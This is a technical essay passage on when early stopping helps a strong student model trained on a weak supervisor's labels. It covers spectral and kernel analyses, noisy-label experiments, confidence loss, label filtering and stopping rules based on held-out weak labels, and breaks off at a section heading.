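A real task is unlikely to consist of a single component. Suppose the example has a third component with the same slow eigenvalue of 0.01, on which both the truth and the supervisor have a coefficient of 0.1. This component makes up only about 1% of the true function's squared size. By the time the student has learned much of it, the student has also copied much of the error on component 2. The best stopping time is now between 10 and 11, and the lowest loss is 0.009, about 35 times as high as before. If the new coefficient is 0.3, the best time is about 69 and the lowest loss is 0.045, half the supervisor's loss.

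Oliveira and Paquette proved that conflicts like this occur in their random-feature setting. One of their cases combines a large component of degree 2 with a very small one of degree 4, and the supervisor is wide enough to learn both. With either component alone, the student could reach the square of the supervisor's error. With both, no stopping time achieves this, because the student cannot learn the small degree-4 component without also copying the degree-4 errors the supervisor makes on the large one. The student's best possible error is on the order of the supervisor's error to the power 5/3.

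That is still a large improvement. They showed that whenever the supervisor has the capacity to learn every component of the true function, the student does much better than its supervisor if training stops within a certain range of times. This range begins once the student has learned the function's highest-degree component, and ends when it reaches the degrees at the limit of the supervisor's capacity, where most of the supervisor's errors are.

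The student gains less when the supervisor cannot learn part of the truth. In another of their cases, the supervisor's error is small only because the component it cannot learn is small. The weak labels contain almost nothing about that component, so the student can improve on the supervisor by at most a constant factor, however well the trainer times the stop.

### Classification and trained features

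All of these results use squared loss, but classifiers usually train with logistic loss, which compares predicted probabilities with labels. With logistic loss, the size of each correction depends on the student's current probabilities, so the components no longer follow separate exponential curves. The student can still be better than its supervisor partway through training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization is Nearly Inevitable (in Linear Models)* (Geng, Hansen and Li, 2026) studies logistic regression, a linear model trained with this loss. According to PulseAugur's *Linear models exhibit weak-to-strong generalization, challenging prior theory*, the paper shows that under certain data distributions the student almost inevitably improves on its supervisor, even without more capacity. Zeinalpour and Najafi say that this effect, like the one studied by Medvedev and colleagues, depends on stopping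 training before convergence, whereas in their own theory the student trains to convergence.

*From Linear to Nonlinear* also uses logistic loss, but it is further from the exactly solvable models because its student, a small convolutional network, learns its own features during training. As described earlier, this student's accuracy can also peak before training ends. An early peak therefore does not require squared loss or fixed features, although the formulas for its timing rely on those assumptions.

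Squared error can rise without affecting accuracy, so the stopping time that is best for squared error can be irrelevant to accuracy. If the two-component example is treated as a yes-or-no task, the sign of the output is the answer and each component is always either +1 or −1. The student's coefficient on component 1 is larger than its coefficient on component 2 at every moment after the start, so its answers are always right, even though its squared error rises 350-fold after t = 5.

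The supervisors in these theories are also unusually good, because they have trained on unlimited true data and their only weakness is their small size. A real weak model has also learned from limited data, and a human supervisor may have misconceptions that are simple and widely shared. Such errors could easily lie in components that the student learns quickly, in which case stopping early would do little to keep them out.

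Pretraining probably helps by making the true task one of the fast components. This would fit the finding in the previous section that students taken from an early stage of pretraining did not benefit from weak labels. Pretraining can also change where the student starts. The formulas assume that the student starts at zero, but one that already knows part of the task starts closer to the truth. In general, a coefficient that starts at c₀ follows:

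c(t) = b + (c₀ − b) × exp(−λt)

If the student in the original example started with 0.9 of the true component, the best stopping time would be about 3 instead of 5. Medvedev and colleagues point out that their limit does not apply to a student that starts from a pretrained predictor, which can be arbitrarily better than its supervisor. If the student already has the right coefficient on every component, any training on the weak labels makes it worse, so the best stopping time is zero.

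## When stopping early gains little

Stopping early helps only if later training lowers true accuracy. In some runs, true accuracy rises or stays level to the end, as it did for the reward models with supervisors nearly their own size. This can also happen when wrong labels affect only the examples that carry them, when the student has too few weak labels to learn to copy its supervisor, or when a change to the training method keeps the student from learning the supervisor's errors.

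### Image networks that fit every random label

The clearest evidence comes from research on noisy labels. In *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs. The training set had 2,800 correctly labeled images of each animal, plus 1,400 images of automobiles randomly labeled "cat" or "dog". A network can fit these random labels only by memorizing them. Over 1,500 epochs, the researchers tracked the networks' accuracy on 2,000 new images of cats and dogs and the share of automobiles memorized.

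Shallow networks and networks with fixed random features followed the usual pattern, in which accuracy on new cats and dogs eventually fell as the networks memorized the automobiles. Larger, deeper networks reached their best accuracy after they had memorized every automobile, and lost little of it afterwards. The same was true with a more typical training recipe, which used randomly cropped and flipped pictures and a changing learning rate. Raising the share of automobiles to as high as 80% changed how accurate the networks became, but didn't cause a substantial late decline.

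The automobiles are a fairly easy case because the test set contains none. In a harder version, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová gave random labels to 1,400 images of cats and dogs instead. About half of those labels would be right by chance, so only around 10% of all training labels were wrong. The deeper networks, except at the smallest size, again did best after fitting all the random labels. Some then lost a visible amount of accuracy.

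In the language-model runs with randomly flipped labels, students often kept improving because they did not learn the flips. These image networks learned all the random labels but performed hardly any worse as a result. A rule that stopped training at the first signs of memorization would have ended their training too soon.

In the older image experiments, accuracy peaked before the network had fitted its labels, but those experiments used different networks and different mixtures of noise. Network size and depth evidently matter, though nobody has yet explained how they prevent the later decline in accuracy.

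### The kernel angle

To find out when a decline can disappear, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a model simple enough to solve. The model uses a kernel, a fixed formula for the similarity of two inputs. It makes each prediction by taking a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs, and training changes only the weights. The inputs are random points on a high-dimensional sphere. A share ε of the training labels is random, and the others follow a linear rule.

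The kernel depends on the overlap between two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Two parts of it matter:

- The linear part, with strength μ₁², is proportional to the overlap. Whatever the model learns through this part also affects its predictions for new inputs.
- The curved part, with strength μ₊², is almost zero for two different inputs, so it makes each training input similar only to itself. The model can use it to store a single label with almost no effect elsewhere.

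The kernel angle γ measures the balance between them, with tan γ = μ₁/μ₊. If the angle is large, the model has little room to store individual labels, and fitting the random ones distorts the rule it applies to new inputs. The change from one behaviour to the other happens at a critical angle:

tan γ_c = 1 / √(π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

| Kernel angle | Error on new inputs during training | Best time to stop |
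|---|---|---|
| Above γ_c | Falls, then rises | Before the end |
| Equal to γ_c | Falls to the lowest level that any of these kernels reaches at any time | At the end |
| Below γ_c | Falls throughout, but ends higher than at γ_c | At the end |

The critical angle is 45.9° if 10% of the labels are random, 39.7° at 20% and 23.5° at 50%, so more noise makes stopping useful for more kernels. For example, the common kernel exp(−η(1 − u)), where u is the overlap, has an angle of about 50° for η = 1 and 34° for η = 2. With 20% random labels, early stopping is therefore needed for η = 1, while training should run to the end for η = 2.

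The number of training examples does not affect the critical angle, but it does affect how much stopping at a good time helps. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mapped the case of a kernel with an angle of 36°, where stopping early helps once more than 26.3% of the labels are random. The gains marked on their map are only 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points of test error.

A curve without a peak does not imply a good model. Below the critical angle, error falls until the end of training because the model learns the rule too weakly, and a different kernel would do better. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found something similar on the cat and dog pictures, where some kernels with little to gain from early stopping were much less accurate than others.

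### What changes when the errors follow a pattern

All of this noise is specific to individual examples. The curved part of the kernel can fit a random label harmlessly because the label is unrelated to any other input. Systematic errors do carry over to new inputs, so the image results do not show that a strong student can safely train to the end on weak labels.

Systematic errors do not always produce a peak either. Suppose the supervisor in the kernel model follows a linear rule that points 18° away from the true one, which makes it wrong on 10% of new inputs. All directions have equal variance in this model, so the student learns the true and false parts of the supervisor's rule at the same speed. By symmetry, its angles to the two rules then satisfy:

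cos(angle to the true rule) = cos 18° × cos(angle to the supervisor's rule)

The student is therefore most accurate when it is closest to the supervisor's rule, and it is never more accurate than the supervisor. If it is still 18° from the supervisor's rule, it is about 25° from the true rule and wrong on 14% of new inputs. Stopping early to avoid the systematic error would make the student worse. As in the spectral account, accuracy can peak partway through training only if the student learns the true rule faster than the systematic error.

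Boncoraglio and Zdeborová caution that their threshold may change if the true rule aligns with particular high-variance directions. Pretraining probably creates a similar alignment for real tasks, so the formula for γ_c should not be used to decide when to stop training a language model.

### Too few weak labels to copy the supervisor

A shortage of weak labels can also limit imitation. In Zeinalpour and Najafi's linear regression model, the supervisor and student have the same p inputs, and each finds the smallest weights that fit its labels exactly. The supervisor learns from noisy true values, and the student learns from the supervisor's outputs on m new examples.

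If m is at least p, only the supervisor's weights fit all the labels, so the student becomes an exact copy. With fewer labels, the student keeps only the part of the supervisor's weights in the directions its training examples cover. On average, it keeps more in high-variance directions. The student improves on the supervisor if the error in the part it loses more than offsets the truth lost with it. If all directions have equal variance, the student loses truth and error in the same proportion and cannot beat its supervisor.

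In one of their simulations, with 400 inputs and a supervisor trained on 200 examples, the student needed about 17 weak labels to outperform its supervisor. When the variances of the inputs shrank somewhat faster, it needed about 38. In both cases, the advantage must disappear by 400 labels, when the student becomes a copy of its supervisor.

The number of features can impose a similar limit. In a second model, both networks use random features, and the student has more of them than the supervisor. In one example, only 20 of 400 inputs matter, the supervisor has 16 features, and the student has 320. According to the formulas, which are exact only for very large models, the student beats its supervisor with about 45 to 143 weak labels. It loses this advantage with more labels, then regains it above about 649. Even with that many labels, the student has too few features to copy its supervisor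 exactly.

These results explain how a fully trained student can beat its supervisor, but they don't show whether an earlier checkpoint would have been better still, because Zeinalpour and Najafi compare the student only with the supervisor. A trainer who deliberately limits the number of labels also has to choose that number. The best choice depends on the noise in the supervisor and on how the truth is spread over the inputs, and the trainer can't see either without true labels.

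### Fitting wrong labels without harm

*From Linear to Nonlinear* explains why the value of stopping early depended on the number of weak labels in its experiments. The weak supervisor cannot use hard signals, but it correctly labels inputs that contain both easy and hard signals, and the student can learn the hard ones from those inputs.

When labels are scarce, the student fits them mainly by memorizing the noise in each input. The correctly and wrongly labelled examples then continue to influence training about equally, and the correct ones are in the majority. Whether the student also learns the hard signals depends on this ratio:

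(number of weak labels × share of inputs with both signals² × hard-signal strength⁴) / (noise strength⁴ × input dimension)

If the ratio is above a certain constant, overfitting is benign, meaning that the student fits every weak label, including the wrong ones, but its true error is still small. The theorem covers the rest of training up to a very distant limit, so there is no late decline in accuracy for early stopping to avoid in that period. If the ratio is below a smaller constant, overfitting is harmful, and the student's error is at least 0.12 times the share of inputs that have only hard signals.

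Under the paper's experimental settings, the ratio is about 0.5 for 75 labels and 13.5 for 2,000. The theorem doesn't give the constants, but these values fit the earlier results, in which only the student in the 2,000-label case ended ahead of its supervisor.

With abundant labels, the student learns both kinds of signal before it memorizes much noise. It soon fits the correctly labelled examples so well that they barely change its weights. The wrongly labelled ones then influence it much more, and it can begin to unlearn the hard signals. The paper gives this as an intuitive but unproven explanation of the late decline in its 20,000-label run.

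### A bound that levels off

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* derives a bound in which error falls and then stays level. In its model, the answer depends on a single direction in the input, and pretraining gives the student a starting direction fairly close to the true one. After T training steps, the bound on the student's expected squared distance from the true direction is, apart from a term that vanishes in high dimensions:

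r^T × D₀ + (1 − r^T) × D∞

Here r is slightly below 1. As T grows, the bound falls steadily from its starting level D₀ to its final level D∞. One part of D∞ depends on the training step size and another on the supervisor's bias.

The upper bound does not prove that training longer is safe, because the actual error can fall well below it and then rise again. This happened in the paper's 2,000-step simulation, where well-pretrained students quickly outperformed the supervisor and then slowly fell back towards its level.

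The bound does not guarantee that the student stays closer to the truth than its supervisor. If the supervisor lies in the region where the analysis applies, the paper's inequalities imply that the supervisor's squared distance from the truth is at most half of D∞. The student could therefore end up as an exact copy of the supervisor without violating the bound.

### Training changes that flatten the curve

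A trainer can also try to prevent the decline. For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, a term that encourages the student to stand by its own answers when they conflict with the weak labels:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α × CE(f(x), f̂(x))

CE is cross-entropy, the usual measure of mismatch between predicted probabilities and targets. The student's probability that an answer is correct is f(x), and the supervisor's is f_w(x). The student's own hard label, f̂(x), is 1 if f(x) is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Burns and colleagues set the threshold so that half of each batch was labeled 1, which suits tasks with equally many correct and incorrect answers.

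The weight α started at 0 and rose over the first 20% of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The student therefore learned mostly from the weak labels at first, and later partly from its own predictions.

The loss is equivalent to training on a mixture of the two labels. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. With α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep its answer. Plain training would push it towards 0.3.

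The confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student. The choice of checkpoint also mattered less, because the student copied fewer of its supervisor's errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, oracle stopping beat stopping on weak labels by 15 percentage points of PGR with plain training, but by only about 5 with the confidence loss.

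The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it can reinforce a student's confident mistakes. In the experiment with the supervisor's answer in every prompt, average PGR was only about 0.05 even with the confidence loss. Burns and colleagues tried stronger weight decay, dropout and low-rank updates, all common ways to restrain a model, and found no significant improvement.

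In the kernel model of Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, a ridge penalty, which discourages large solutions, can work better than early stopping. If the kernel angle is above γ_c, a model trained to convergence with the right penalty can have a lower error than the best early-stopped model without one. But the right penalty depends on the share of random labels, which a trainer without true labels would have to estimate.

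### Better labels and harder questions

Another option is to remove wrong labels before training. Shi and colleagues did this by keeping only the maths problems on which enough of the supervisor's ten answers agreed. On GSM8K, the student's accuracy rose from 75.2% to 80.3%, which raised PGR a lot because the supervisor and the strong ceiling were less than 6 points apart.

Stricter filtering made the labels more accurate, but beyond some point it made the student worse. On MATH, a second and harder benchmark, filtering lowered the average difficulty of the remaining problems from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and reduced the share about counting and probability from 10.8% to 4.3%. The supervisor was most consistent on easy problems, so the filter removed many of the hard ones that the student needed.

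To recover the discarded problems, Shi and colleagues had the first-stage student answer them and again kept only its consistent answers. In this second stage, they then trained a fresh copy of the strong model on both sets. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 81.5%, a PGR of 121%, which means this student beat the one trained on true labels. The second filter was necessary, because with the first-stage threshold at 60%, adding the new answers unfiltered lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 78.8%.

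The best threshold varied between tasks, and choosing it by test accuracy requires true labels. But much of the gain did not depend on choosing the best threshold, since the least strict first-stage threshold in one comparison still gave 79.0% on GSM8K. The method's effect on the best stopping time is unknown because Shi and colleagues report only final scores after two epochs of training.

### The cost of always stopping early

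A rule that always stops early will lose accuracy whenever the student is still improving. Suppose such a rule gains 3 points over the last checkpoint in runs where accuracy peaks early, but loses 4 points in the other runs. It breaks even only if about 57% of runs peak early. If 40% do, it loses 1.2 points on average, and the trainer would do better to use the last checkpoint.

A good stopping rule must therefore be able to select the last checkpoint. Signs of memorization alone are not enough to decide when to stop, because a student may memorize random labels with little harm, or learn systematic errors without memorizing anything.

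The trainer knows some of the relevant facts, including the sizes of the two models, the number of weak labels and whether training uses a confidence loss. The last checkpoint is a more sensible default when the gap between the models is small or the method already limits imitation, while a large gap and plain training give more reason to look for a peak. But the kind of errors the supervisor makes also matters, and the trainer has to infer that from the weak labels and the student's behaviour.

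## Stopping on held-out weak labels

The simplest rule that needs no true labels is ordinary early stopping with weak labels in place of true ones. It ends training when the student stops getting better at predicting the supervisor's answers to held-out questions. How close this point is to the peak in true accuracy depends on the supervisor's mistakes.

### The procedure

1. Set aside some of the weakly labelled examples as a validation set and train the student on the rest.
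2. At regular intervals, compare the student's answers on the validation set with the weak labels.
3. If the score is the best so far, save the checkpoint.
4. Stop after a fixed number of checks in a row without a new best score (the patience), and go back to the saved checkpoint.

*Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) calls stopping on held-out weak labels "noisy early stopping". The score can be the student's loss, accuracy or ROC AUC on those labels. Accuracy here is the same as weak-label agreement.

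Burns and colleagues used accuracy for their language tasks, in runs of at most two epochs. EleutherAI's team used ROC AUC, in runs of up to three epochs. Except when comparing loss functions, they also added a confidence loss much like Burns and colleagues'. Four of their 25 datasets were so easy that every model was nearly perfect. On the other 21, the student always beat its supervisor.

We can learn little about the stopping rule from that success, because the team compared training methods and stopped all the students in the same way. They concluded that someone still has to check whether a student has generalized in the right direction. Held-out weak labels are not enough for this check, which by the team's account takes "a ground-truth signal more reliable than naive human supervision".

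### When the errors are random flips

The rule works best if the errors are random. Suppose that a task has two possible answers and that each weak label has the same probability r of being wrong, whatever the input. The student agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so on new inputs:

weak-label accuracy = r + (1 − 2r) × true accuracy

If r is below 50%, the two accuracies rise and fall together and peak at the same checkpoint. With 30% of labels flipped, a checkpoint with a true accuracy of 84% scores 63.6% on the weak labels, and one with 79% scores 61.6%. The better checkpoint still scores higher, even though both scores look poor.

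The flips do make the comparison less precise, because they shrink a 5-point difference to 2 points. Suppose the two checkpoints give different answers on 15% of inputs and the validation set has 1,000 examples. With true labels, the difference would be about four times the typical sampling error, and the trainer would almost never choose the wrong checkpoint. With weak labels, it would be only about 1.6 times the sampling error, and the trainer would choose wrongly about 5% of the time. Restoring the original precision would take roughly six times as many validation examples. When labelled data is scarce, a validation set that large may leave too little to train on, as Toner and Storkey point out.

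For c classes and a share η of labels flipped evenly to the other classes, Toner and Storkey give the general formula:

weak-label error = η + (1 − cη / (c − 1)) × true error

With ten classes, the rule can therefore work when fewer than 90% of the labels are wrong, given enough validation data. They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, by replacing 80% of the labels with random digits. Some of the random digits were correct by chance, so about 72% of the labels were wrong. A network trained with the usual cross-entropy loss reached 88.4% true accuracy with early stopping on weak labels, 88.3% with early stopping on true labels, and 34.2% without early stopping.

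### When some classes have more errors than others

Toner and Storkey also proved that evenly spread random flips are the only kind of label error for which the rule is always right, whatever the data and models. The rule can fail when errors are uneven. Suppose the true answers are half "yes" and half "no", and the supervisor labels every true "yes" correctly but mislabels a random 40% of the true "no" cases. If a later checkpoint gains 5 points of accuracy on the "yes" cases and loses 10 on the "no" cases, its true accuracy falls by 2.5 points. But its weak-label accuracy rises by 1.5 points, because the mislabeled cases reduce the measured loss on the "no" cases from 10 points to 2.

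ROC AUC avoids this particular problem. Let α be the share of true "no" cases among the examples labelled "yes", and β the share of true "yes" cases among those labelled "no". If errors depend only on the true class, then:

weak-label AUC = (1 − α − β) × true AUC + (α + β) / 2

The two AUCs therefore peak at the same point in training as long as α + β < 1. This supports EleutherAI's choice of score, but only when errors depend on the class alone.

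Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved a guarantee for accuracy under the same kind of class-dependent error. It requires the correct label to be more common within each class than any particular wrong label. If a perfect classifier is among the candidates, it then has the highest weak-label accuracy, and any classifier close to that maximum is nearly perfect. More exactly:

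true error ≤ (highest possible weak-label accuracy − observed weak-label accuracy) / smallest gap

The gap is the difference between how often a class receives its correct label and how often it receives a particular wrong one. If these rates are 60% and 40%, a classifier whose accuracy on the weak labels is 2 points below the maximum has a true error of at most 10%.

Chen and colleagues also bound the sampling error. With 1,000 validation examples, there is at most a 1% chance that a given classifier's measured weak-label accuracy is more than 4.8 points too high. But when the smallest gap is 20 points, 4.8 points of weak-label accuracy can correspond to 24 points of true accuracy. A trainer who compares many checkpoints on the same validation set is also more likely to be misled by a score that is high by chance.

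The guarantee is of little use when no checkpoint comes close to perfect. Toner and Storkey calculated that if 40% of each class's labels move to one other class and the best weak-label accuracy during training is 50%, the chosen checkpoint could be up to 33 points less accurate than the best one.

In practice, image networks have done far better than this worst case. Chen and colleagues trained a large network on CIFAR-10, using 5,000 of the 50,000 noisy training examples for validation. The percentages in the table are true accuracies.

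| Label errors | Last checkpoint | Chosen on weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, spread evenly | 74.2% | 90.1% |
| 60%, spread evenly | 59.2% | 82.5% |
| 40% in certain classes, towards similar ones (such as deer to horse) | 79.5% | 89.1% |

With training methods that already limit overfitting, the gains were often much smaller, and in a few cases the chosen checkpoint was slightly worse than the last one.

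Toner and Storkey tested ten noisy image datasets with six loss functions each. In 93% of these combinations, stopping on weak labels did as well as stopping on true labels, meaning it scored higher or the ranges of uncertainty overlapped. This surprised them because their theoretical guarantees were weak for most of the datasets.

There is a partial explanation for why held-out weak labels can identify a good epoch to stop at. A network can make several kinds of mistake, and label errors change how much each kind counts in the weak-label score. If every kind becomes rarer up to a certain epoch and more common after it, that epoch is the best one however much each kind counts. In an experiment with the digits 0, 1 and 2, the two kinds of mistake were rarest at epochs 5 and 6.

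How well this works depends on how the model learns. On an artificial dataset with about 42% of labels shifted to the next class, Toner and Storkey used weak-label accuracy to choose the depth of a decision tree, a model that classifies inputs through a series of simple tests. The chosen tree was 18 points less accurate than the best one. When they trained a neural network on the same data, the same rule stopped training close to the best epoch.

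### When the student can predict the errors

A weak supervisor's mistakes usually depend on the question, and the student may learn to predict them. The earlier relation between accuracy, agreement and copied errors shows what this does to the rule. On a yes-or-no task, let a be the supervisor's accuracy, c the student's accuracy on questions the supervisor gets right, and e the share of the supervisor's errors that the student copies. Then:

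true accuracy = ac + (1 − a)(1 − e)

weak-label agreement = ac + (1 − a)e

Accuracy and agreement differ only in the last term, where copied errors lower accuracy but raise agreement. In the following example, the supervisor's accuracy is 70%.

| | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the supervisor is right (c) | 90% | 95% |
| Share of errors copied (e) | 40% | 70% |
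| True accuracy | 81% | 75.5% |
| Weak-label agreement | 75% | 87.5% |

The student matches more of the supervisor's correct answers, which adds 3.5 points to both true accuracy and agreement with the weak labels. It also copies more of the supervisor's errors, which lowers true accuracy by 9 points and raises agreement by 9. Overall, true accuracy falls by 5.5 points and agreement rises by 12.5, so the rule picks the worse checkpoint. A larger validation set with weak labels would make the trainer more confident in this choice without correcting it.

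The rule can detect overfitting only when it makes the student worse at predicting the supervisor's labels on new inputs. Memorizing randomly flipped labels does this, but learning the supervisor's systematic errors makes the student better at predicting those labels.

Random flips are a special case of the same formulas. Nothing in a held-out question predicts whether its label was flipped, so the student is equally accurate on correctly and incorrectly labelled questions, and e equals 1 − c. Agreement then depends only on c and rises with true accuracy.

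Toner and Storkey express the general problem as a covariance, a measure of how two quantities vary together. If the probability of a wrong label varies between inputs and averages r, their result for two classes becomes:

weak-label accuracy = r + (1 − 2r) × true accuracy − 2 × covariance

The covariance is between the student being right on an input and the weak label for that input being wrong. It is zero when labels are flipped at random with the same probability on every input, and negative when the student tends to make errors on the same inputs as the supervisor. In the example, this last term adds 12.6 points to the earlier checkpoint's weak-label accuracy and 27.3 points to the later one's. Because the term changes so much during training, weak-label accuracy no longer tracks true accuracy.

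Their experiments also assume that the most likely label for each input is the correct one. When they increased the share of wrong labels on two image datasets, stopping on weak labels worked as well as stopping on true labels until this assumption failed, and then immediately did worse. A weak supervisor always gives the same answer to the same question, so the assumption fails on every question it gets wrong. Soft labels do not change this, because the supervisor's most probable answer to those questions is still wrong.

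A trainer can check for predictable errors by comparing the model's agreement with held-out weak labels to the supervisor's accuracy. According to the theorem by Chen and colleagues, if errors depend only on the true class, no model can agree with those labels more often than they are right. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so those supervisors' errors must have depended on more than the true class. Without true labels, a trainer could estimate the supervisor's accuracy from its average confidence if that confidence is reliable, and Burns and colleagues found that it usually was. High agreement is a reason to distrust the stopping rule, but it doesn't identify the right checkpoint. In the example, even the better checkpoint agrees with the supervisor on 75% of questions, 5 points above the supervisor's accuracy.

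### Results with more realistic errors

One of Toner and Storkey's ten datasets has labels similar to those from a weak supervisor. They trained a linear classifier on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and replaced a random share of the labels with its predictions, which were right only 28% of the time. Stopping on weak labels gave a lower average accuracy than stopping on true labels with all six loss functions, and a lower one than not stopping at all with three of them. Some of these differences were within the uncertainty of the results, and with cross-entropy loss all three approaches ended within a percentage point of each other. This was an easier case than weak-to-strong training because the remaining labels were all true.

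Chen and colleagues got a better result on Clothing1M, a collection of a million photos with real labelling errors. The checkpoint chosen on weak labels had a true accuracy of 69.1%, against 69.0% for one chosen on true labels. The last checkpoint had about 68%, so the choice of checkpoint made little difference. For medical images, *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) reports true accuracy at the epoch that scores best on noisy validation labels, alongside the best and final accuracies, so readers can see how much accuracy this stopping rule loses.

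Experiments with text show how much the type of error matters for a pretrained model. In *Is BERT Robust to Label Noise?*, Zhu, Hedderich and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model BERT and used noisy validation labels to decide when to stop. On news articles with 40% random label errors, this rule found the peak in true accuracy. With 70% random errors, accuracy was only about 10% lower than with true labels.

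Zhu and colleagues then used news in Hausa and Yorùbá, with labels from simple rules. One rule used a list of African countries and capitals to find texts for the topic "Africa". In Hausa, about half of the labels were wrong, and accuracy was up to 35% lower than with true labels. The losses of the student, BERT, on right and wrong labels were much harder to tell apart than with random errors, so they concluded that BERT was fitting both at similar rates. In that case, there may have been no good checkpoint to find, and stopping on true labels might not have helped much either.

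Small validation sets also make accuracy measurements noisy. The Yorùbá set had 189 examples, so the sampling error in a single measurement could be around 3.6 points.

In *Weaker Than You Think*, Zhu and colleagues used weak validation labels to choose the stopping time together with other training settings. On average over eight language datasets with rule-based labels, this worked no better than choosing the settings at random. The result is bad news for the rule but does not isolate it, because a poor choice of the other settings could have the same effect. When the researchers used true validation labels, most of the benefit usually came from the first 30 or so examples per class. A trainer who can get even a few dozen reliable answers may therefore do better with those than with thousands of weak labels. (They also found that training directly on the reliable answers was often a better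 use of them.)

### A weak-label loss that keeps falling

The two-component example from the section on learning speeds shows the same failure for squared loss. There, the student learns the truth quickly and the supervisor's error slowly. Its loss on held-out weak labels at time t is:

exp(−2t) + 0.09 × exp(−0.02t)

Both terms shrink throughout training, so the weak-label loss never reaches a minimum. True loss is lowest near t = 5, but a rule that stops training at the minimum of the weak-label loss never triggers, and the student eventually copies the whole error.

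For squared loss, the difference between what the trainer sees and what actually happens has an exact form:

change in true loss = change in weak-label loss + 2 × average of (supervisor's error × change in student's prediction)

The supervisor's error here is its prediction minus the true value. Between t = 5 and the end of training, the weak-label loss falls by 0.081. The last term is 0.171, because the student's predictions move in the direction of the supervisor's error, so the true loss rises by 0.090. Li and Cai use similar algebra to compare students of different supervisors. In their linear setting, a trainer can rank the students using a small number of averages like this one, without knowing the whole true function. But the trainer can't compute these averages from unlabelled data and weak labels alone.

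The student's weak-label loss drops steeply while it learns the true component and slowly afterwards, so a trainer could stop when the fall slows instead of waiting for it to end. The two components contribute equally to the fall near t = 3.5. Stopping there gives a true loss of about 0.001, four times the lowest possible loss but almost 90 times smaller than the supervisor's.

In practice, the trainer would have to choose a threshold for "slow".

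| Stop when the weak-label loss falls by less than this per unit of time | Stopping time | True loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.049 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.0042 |
| 0.0034 | 3.5 | 0.0010 |
| 0.001 | 29 | 0.0058 |
| 0.0001 | 145 | 0.053 |

The threshold doesn't have to be exact. Any value between 0.01 and 0.001 gives a true loss at least 15 times smaller than the supervisor's, although the stopping time varies from 2.7 to 29.

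This tolerance exists because the student learns the true component 100 times as fast as the error. A real student probably learns many components at a range of speeds, so the curve would bend gradually. If the loss falls in proportion to 1/t, for example, a slope threshold ten times lower means stopping about three times later, and no point on the curve stands out as the place to stop. The trainer also has to measure the slope on a finite validation set, where random variation can easily hide a drop of 0.003, especially if the training steps are noisy.

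Even a sharp bend can be the wrong place to stop, because it marks the end of fast learning, and the model may still be learning the truth slowly. In the earlier variant with an added slow true component of 0.3, the best time to stop is about t = 69, where the true loss is 0.045. Fast and slow learning contribute equally to the fall at about t = 3.2, and stopping there leaves a true loss of 0.086, only slightly below the supervisor's 0.09.

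### Loss, accuracy and soft labels

Loss and accuracy can favour different checkpoints even when the errors are random. Suppose 30% of yes-or-no labels are flipped. Checkpoint A is right on 90% of questions and always gives its answer a probability of 70%. Checkpoint B is right on every question and always gives its answer a probability of 95%.

| | True accuracy | Weak-label accuracy | Weak-label cross-entropy |
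|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint A | 90% | 66% | 0.64 |
| Checkpoint B | 100% | 70% | 0.93 |

Checkpoint B, the better one, has higher accuracy against the weak labels but also higher, and so worse, loss. Cross-entropy heavily penalizes a confident answer that disagrees with the label, and B is confidently right on the 30% of questions with wrong labels. A rule based on loss may therefore stop training when the student becomes more confident, even though its answers are still improving. This is a reason to monitor accuracy, as Toner and Storkey do, whatever loss the student trains on.

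Soft labels have a similar drawback. If the supervisor assigns the correct answer a probability of 70%, the student's loss is lowest when it also assigns 70%. Assigning 95% increases the loss, even if the extra confidence is justified.

Soft labels can still make the accuracy comparison less misleading. The trainer can average the probability that the supervisor gives to the student's answers instead of counting agreements, so that disagreement lowers the score less where the supervisor is unsure. Suppose the supervisor in the earlier example, which is 70% accurate, gives its answers a probability of 95% when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The later checkpoint's lead then shrinks from 12.5 points to about 5, but it still leads despite its lower true accuracy. On any single question, the student scores highest by giving the supervisor's preferred answer, so soft labels can reduce the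 reward for copying but never penalize it.

### How long to wait

A short patience can end training during a temporary dip. Toner and Storkey used a patience of ten epochs. On CIFAR-10 with label errors between similar classes, training to the end gave a higher average accuracy than stopping on weak labels with all six loss functions, in one case by almost 10 points. Training to the end also beat stopping on true labels every time, so the main problem was probably that the runs stopped before a later improvement, not that the validation set had label errors.

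Toner and Storkey warn about a specific form of this, double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. When only about 5% of labels are wrong, the second fall can bring accuracy higher than the first did. A stopping rule that allows a longer stretch of training without improvement can reach the second fall, but it takes more computation.

Fine-tuning a strong student often takes only one to three epochs, so a patience measured in whole epochs may never take effect. The trainer would have to check the student several times per epoch and measure patience in checks. When the weak labels contain systematic errors, more patience can do harm by giving the student longer to copy them. A shorter patience might end training at a chance dip in agreement, before the student has copied many errors. If agreement rises at every check, as it can when the student is steadily learning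 its supervisor's mistakes, the rule returns the last checkpoint whatever the patience.

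## Stopping on prediction changes, gradients and memorization tests

Held-out weak labels become a poor guide once the student can predict the supervisor's mistakes. Several other stopping rules use no held-out labels and instead look for signs that a network is memorizing individual training examples. Researchers developed them for noisy labels or for ordinary training on small datasets, mostly with image classifiers that started from random weights. No published experiment seems to have tried any of them on a strong student with a weak supervisor, so the arguments for and against using them there are untested.

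### Label Wave

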